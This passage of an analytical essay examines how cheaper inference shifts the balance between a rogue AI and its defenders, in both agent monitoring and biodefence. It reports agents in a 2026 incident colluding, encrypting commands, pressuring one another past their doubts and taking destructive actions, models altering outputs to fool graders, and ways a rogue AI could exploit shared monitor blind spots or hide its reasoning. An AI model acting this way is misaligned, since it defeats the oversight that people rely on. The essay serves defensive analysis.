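A monitor usually costs much less to run than the agent it watches, because a chip can process a long passage all at once but has to generate text one token at a time. Suppose a company spends $1 million on its agents and $50,000 on monitors that read everything they write. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the same budgets pay for ten times as many agents and enough monitoring to cover them all. Monitoring still costs 5% as much as the agents, as the symmetry argument implies.

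Published figures suggest that the cost of monitoring has fallen even faster than this. The classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which mainly block content about weapons, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reported that the next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), added about 1%. It runs a very cheap check on every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. Both systems look for dangerous conversations rather than misbehaving agents, but a developer could monitor agents in the same two stages.

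But the cost stays proportional only if the monitor can judge each agent separately. The roughly 700 agents in the July break-in should have been isolated from one another, but according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they worked together on goals that none could have reached alone. A monitor that compared every pair among 700 agents would make about 245,000 comparisons. With 7,000 agents, it would make 24.5 million, a hundred times as many. Developers can avoid most of these comparisons by monitoring the places where agents could interact, such as the shared server in this case, but they first have to identify those places.

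### False alarms and human review

Someone has to investigate the alerts that monitors raise. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because recognising misconduct in one run is very different from issuing useful alerts across millions of runs. This is too pessimistic if OpenAI's estimate of when the monitors would have caught the agents is even roughly right, but that estimate doesn't cover how many harmless runs they would also have flagged.

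Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Reviewing those 1,000 false alarms, at ten minutes each, is a full day's work for about 21 people. If cheaper inference leads to ten times as many actions, there are 10,000 false alarms a day, and the company needs about 208 people to review them.

The next table shows what happens if the staff doesn't grow and can review about 1,100 alarms a day. It assumes that one action in 100,000 is harmful and that the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions.

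| | False alarms reaching staff | Harmful actions that staff see |
|---|---|---|
| A million actions | 1,000 | 9 of 10 |
| Ten million, nothing else changes | 10,000 | About 10 of 100 |
| Ten million, a tenth of the false-alarm rate | 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Ten million, a second AI dismisses 90% of false alarms and 5% of true ones | 1,000 | About 86 of 100 |

In the second row, the monitor still flags 90 of the 100 harmful actions, but staff have time to review only about a ninth of the alarms. The company has therefore lost most of its oversight, even though it has kept up its spending on monitoring.

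Cheaper inference helps most in the last row. The second AI reads only the 10,000 or so flagged actions out of ten million, so each review can cost a hundred times as much as the first monitor's and add only 10% to the total cost of monitoring. For instance, the second AI could read everything an agent did that day instead of a single command. Hugging Face's system did something similar when it combined signals that looked harmless separately.

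False alarms have fallen more slowly than costs, at least for Anthropic's classifiers. The first version made the company's models refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, and the second refuses 0.05%. At a million requests a day, wrongful refusals would fall from 3,800 to at most 500. If requests had grown tenfold in the same year, wrongful refusals could have risen to as many as 5,000 a day.

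Developers can also reduce false alarms without using more inference. SANS recommends planting fake passwords and systems, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake password, so an alarm from one is almost always worth investigating. Prevention also reduces the work of monitoring. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

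However, cheaper inference may also increase the share of actions that are harmful. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to test the limits of their environment and join other agents' message board when they had longer to reason. They were especially persistent on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. If developers use cheaper inference to let agents work longer on hard problems, the number of real alarms could grow faster than the number of actions.

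### How long it takes to stop

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the people on call have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

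At the pace of the intrusion's busiest day, agents would take about three actions in those 35 seconds and 320 in the hour that notification and review could take. The halt is already fast enough that speeding it up would help very little. It also works only on OpenAI's own jobs, so it could not stop a copy of the model running on someone else's chips.

An hour's delay in responding to an alarm matters more as agents speed up. Suppose that each action has a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing something irreversible and a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm. The chance that the harm comes before the alarm is about one in six at any speed, because faster agents also set off the alarm sooner. After the alarm, an hour's delay adds about a 3% chance of irreversible harm at the intrusion's average of 163 actions an hour, and 28% if the agents act ten times faster. If the system stopped them automatically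 within 35 seconds of the alarm, the added chance would be only about 0.3%, even at the higher speed.

OpenAI wants to reach fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, but false alarms make this difficult. If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each action, it will stop about 63% of harmless 1,000-action jobs at least once. Reducing that to 1% requires a false-alarm rate a hundred times lower. Longer jobs need even lower rates, and cheaper inference encourages longer jobs. Companies could limit automatic shutdown to a few unmistakable signs, such as an agent creating its own administrator account, and leave the rest to people.

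### Monitors that miss the same things

Cheaper inference also lets a developer have several monitors check each action. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, two monitors together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. But copies of the same model don't have independent errors. If half of each copy's misses come from a blind spot that every copy shares, two copies together miss about 5.3% of harmful actions, and a hundred copies still miss 5%. A rogue AI that knew about the blind spot could exploit it every time, and it would be most likely to know about it if the monitors were copies of itself.

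Copies of the same model sometimes behaved differently in the July incident. Some agents read the message board, recognised what the others were doing as unethical, and refused to take part. Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But agents could also talk each other out of their doubts. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A monitor that reads what agents write could be persuaded in the same way.

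Using monitors from different developers should help. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to analyse the attack, came from a different company than the attacking agents, and it helped decipher most of the commands they had encrypted. But different models also share some errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second developer's model is therefore a more useful monitor than another copy of the first, but less useful than an independent check.

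Defenders have another advantage if they keep records the agents can't change. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs to hide cheating from the automatic grader. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read, and the models wrote openly about the deception in their chain of thought. This is encouraging, but the models were mostly trying to fool the grader and made little effort to hide from people. An AI that expected someone to read its reasoning might write less of it down. Protecting the logs is also harder when agents can gain administrator access to a research cluster.

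Only those running a model can read its chain of thought. Hugging Face had to work from its own records and from logs it recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. If a rogue AI ran on its own chips, its victims would see only what it did to their systems, so cheaper inference would not help them read its reasoning.

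## Engineered pathogens and defences that must be manufactured

Once someone has written a software patch, copying it costs almost nothing, even if people are slow to install it. But every vaccine dose and mask has to be manufactured and delivered. If a rogue AI got people to release an engineered pathogen, defenders might use AI to understand it within days, while nearly everyone could remain unprotected for months.

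### One release and billions of people to protect

Many people who work on biosecurity think attackers have the advantage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei calls biology the area that worries him most. A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Much of the damage is done before they respond, unless they act extremely fast, which they rarely do. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defence might keep up with enough investment.

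Amodei is mainly concerned with people who misuse AI. He argues that few people now have both the skill and the motive to cause a pandemic. AI could give the skill to people who already have the motive. A rogue AI might have both, and it can't fall ill.

The number of copies a rogue AI can run matters less in an attack with an engineered pathogen than in other kinds of attack. Planning the attack takes a certain amount of inference, but the pathogen spreads without more inference after its release. A rogue AI with 14,000 copies wouldn't necessarily do more harm than one with 1,400 if the smaller one could finish the plan. The defenders may have a thousand times as many copies, but these help only if they can prevent the release or protect people afterwards.

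### Where the days go in a response

Defenders first have to notice an unusual illness and confirm that it is spreading. They then work out what the pathogen is, design a vaccine or treatment, test it on people, produce it in quantity and get it to those who need it. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how a 300-day response might divide up, and what happens if cheaper inference makes analysis and design ten times faster:

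| Step | Days now | Days after the gain | What cheaper inference can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 | 30 | Spot patterns in health data, once somebody has collected it |
| Analysis | 20 | 2 | Most of the work |
| Design | 40 | 4 | Most of the work, apart from laboratory tests |
| Trials | 120 | 120 | Draft plans and analyse results |
| Manufacture | 50 | 50 | Help to plan production |
| Delivery | 40 | 40 | Help to plan routes and supplies |
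| Total | 300 | 246 | |

Analysis and design take 60 of the 300 days. Making them ten times faster saves 54 days, or 18% of the total. Even if they took no time, the response would still take 240 days.

Getting a vaccine 18% sooner can prevent much more than 18% of the harm. If cases double every 20 days, an outbreak that begins with one case reaches about 33,000 after 300 days, but only about 5,000 after 246. If they double every five days, the outbreak passes a billion cases after 150 days, and the vaccine comes far too late on either schedule. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid each other, but the time saved still helps most when the disease spreads slowly.

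### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

A natural outbreak recently tested defenders. On May 17, 2026, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the best-known Ebola virus. There was no approved vaccine against Bundibugyo.

Governments and health agencies already had a goal for such emergencies, the 100 Days Mission, which aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks progress, had warned in January in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) that this was "not yet achievable in many areas".

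Accounts of the Bundibugyo ebolavirus emergency support this. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes the first months from inside CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) and CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) give the later dates.

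| Days since the declaration | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 days before | WHO receives the first reports of cases |
| 68 | The first volunteer receives a vaccine designed for this virus, in a safety trial |
| 100 | Two such vaccines are in safety trials and none has approval |
| 162 | A trial of protection against the disease begins, using Ervebo, a vaccine for the related Ebola virus |
| 197 | The first vaccine designed for this virus joins that trial |

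By day 197 the country had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, and it still had no approved vaccine for the virus.

Design did not hold back the Bundibugyo vaccine. Oxford University adapted a technology it had already used against COVID-19 by changing the genetic instructions the vaccine carries. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) notes that Moderna, using a different adaptable technology, designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours. Doing that design work ten times faster would save about 32 hours.

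Manufacturing at this scale was also fast. The Serum Institute of India produced the first trial doses two weeks after receiving the materials. By late July, when the safety trial of 50 adults had barely begun, it had stockpiled about 620,000 doses, according to Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026). It could do this because funders were willing to pay for doses that might prove useless. But 620,000 doses are fewer than one for every 10,000 people in the world, so factory capacity would matter much more in a global pandemic.

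The Oxford vaccine took 129 days, nearly two thirds of the time since the declaration, to get from its first injection in a volunteer to the trial of whether it protects people. That trial vaccinates contacts of confirmed patients, so researchers have to find the patients, trace their contacts in a region affected by conflict and wait to see who falls ill.

Other delays had little to do with a shortage of analysis. IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* reports that clinics had no approved bedside test for the virus and depended on distant laboratories, which delayed confirming cases and isolating patients. CEPI had laboratories ready with methods and samples from survivors, but moving samples and agreeing on cross-border transfers took time. In late August, Lurie and Kelland warned that late-stage trials would be delayed unless CEPI received another $128 million.

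The vaccine's history is even stronger evidence that ideas weren't what was lacking. National Geographic's *Why existing vaccines won’t help this Ebola outbreak* reports that an early Bundibugyo vaccine protected every infected monkey in a 2013 experiment. The vaccine never attracted the investment needed for a licence, because most Ebola outbreaks involved other species of the virus.

An engineered pathogen could be harder to deal with, because researchers might not have the head start they had on this Ebola virus after more than a decade of work on others. But a disease that threatened rich countries would probably attract money and trial volunteers much faster.

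### Speeding up the slow steps

AI may eventually shorten trials and production as well. In the 300-day example, halving the length of the trials would save 60 days. Manufacturing the vaccine during the trials, as the Serum Institute did, would save another 50. Together with faster analysis and design, these changes would cut the response time from 300 days to 136.

Manufacturing early saves almost as much time as the 54 days saved by a tenfold gain in inference, and it needs no AI. It does require somebody to accept a financial risk. allAfrica's *Gavi Signs Agreement With Serum Institute of India to Secure Rapid Access* (2026) reports that in November Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries, agreed to buy up to 1.5 million doses of the Oxford vaccine. The purchase still depends on trial results and regulators' approval.

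Trials can go faster than they used to. A randomised trial of two Ebola treatments enrolled its 200th patient 14 weeks after the outbreak was declared, and IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026) calls it the fastest ever for Ebola treatments. Regulators can also move quickly when they know a technology well. Moderna's update of its COVID-19 vaccine for the Omicron variant took nine weeks from the change of strain to approval.

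AI could contribute more to vaccine testing than it has so far. CEPI says researchers still can't measure an immune response quickly. If AI helped them find an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts protection, regulators might approve a vaccine without waiting for enough people to catch the disease. But researchers would have to establish that link in real patients beforehand, and running more copies of an AI wouldn't make volunteers' immune systems respond faster.

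### The attacker's physical steps

A rogue AI would face physical obstacles too. It has no body, so it would have to hire, deceive or threaten people, or take control of laboratory equipment. Amodei accepts that a biological attack still takes great skill and includes practical steps that can go wrong. A rogue AI that still relied on people to run power stations and make chips might also prefer threatening a pandemic to causing one.

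These obstacles would make cheaper inference help both sides equally only if it sped up the attack as little as it speeds up the defence. Amodei thinks materials have become much easier to get and that expertise remains the main barrier. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack takes 300 days to prepare, including 180 days of research and planning. Making the research and planning ten times faster would save the attacker 162 days, three times the defenders' 54. If practical work took up 240 of the attacker's 300 days, both sides would save 54 days.

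Even if attackers and defenders saved the same amount of time, the effects would differ. An attacker prepares before anyone else knows about the plan, so faster preparation means an earlier attack or more attempts. The defenders' 246 days begin only when people start to fall ill.

Prevention is therefore the part of biological defence that gains most from cheap inference. Companies that make DNA to order can use AI to check each order for dangerous sequences, and cheaper inference makes those checks cheaper. This only helps if the companies screen their orders, and few seem to do it well. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that screening should have stopped. When he wrote, no US federal rule required suppliers to screen.

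AI developers can also block requests for help with biological weapons, but a rogue AI running its own copy could avoid those safeguards, just as it could in hacking.

### Masks, clean air and stockpiles

Some defences can be made before a pathogen appears. Good masks, air filters and ultraviolet light that disinfects the air in occupied rooms work against many airborne diseases, including new ones. In the 300-day example, stockpiled masks would need only detection and delivery, which take 70 days. People who already had masks at home could use them as soon as they were warned, and a filter that is always on would help before anyone noticed the outbreak.

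These measures can stop an outbreak without curing anybody. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. If masks and clean air prevent 70% of those infections, each person infects 0.75 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. If they prevent only half, each person infects 1.25 others, so the outbreak still grows, but much more slowly. That slower growth makes the 54 days saved on a vaccine worth more.

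This is the best reply to the claim that attackers must always win in biology, because it removes most of the defenders' delay. But Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, so cleaner air would have done little in the Congo. The defence also depends on people wearing the masks and building owners maintaining the filters.

The cost of these defences is mostly materials, factories and shipping. At an assumed $10 each, reusable masks for all 8 billion people in the world would cost about $80 billion, less than 1% of the $13.8 trillion in lost output that CEPI attributes to COVID-19. Cheaper inference might help somebody design a better mask, but it would hardly change what it costs to make and ship the masks.

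Governments have recently spent less on preparation. IPPS reports that the United States, Britain, Germany and France all cut funding for international health and research in 2025. The United States also closed a programme for new vaccines and a group of research centres for antiviral drugs. A rogue AI could benefit from these cuts years later, because more inference would not produce the missing stockpiles in time.

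### AI for biodefence, and the institutions around it

AI companies have started to give defenders special access to their biology models. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme OpenAI announced in May that pays for selected developers to use the model for defence. Since September, OpenAI has offered the model worldwide to organisations it approves, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

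One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens DNA orders by what each sequence does, so it can catch new designs as well as known ones. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is exploring how AI can help choose promising treatments before testing them. CEPI also received access, partly for work on the Ebola outbreak.

These are sensible uses, but the announcement describes plans rather than results. CEPI's own review of the first 100 days credits adaptable vaccine technologies and arrangements made before the outbreak, and doesn't mention AI. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, public health services and trust.

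Some critics think the idea of an offense-defense balance is misleading here, because it encourages people to expect safety from inventions alone. They argue that the balance varies with who is attacking whom and why. In their fictional example, a country has a biological weapon but doesn't use it, because the disease would spread back across the border. When a neighbour builds walls to keep out a different enemy, the walls also keep the disease from returning, which makes a biological attack more attractive. The critics accept that some defensive technology is promising, especially in biology, but they put more weight on institutions that build alliances, investigate threats and stop attackers.

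The example of the walls has little bearing on a rogue AI, because a pathogen cannot infect it. The argument about institutions does apply, and the Ebola outbreak supports it. An equal gain in inference does not give defenders an equal gain in finished defences, because somebody still has to pay for the trials, run the factories and reach the patients.
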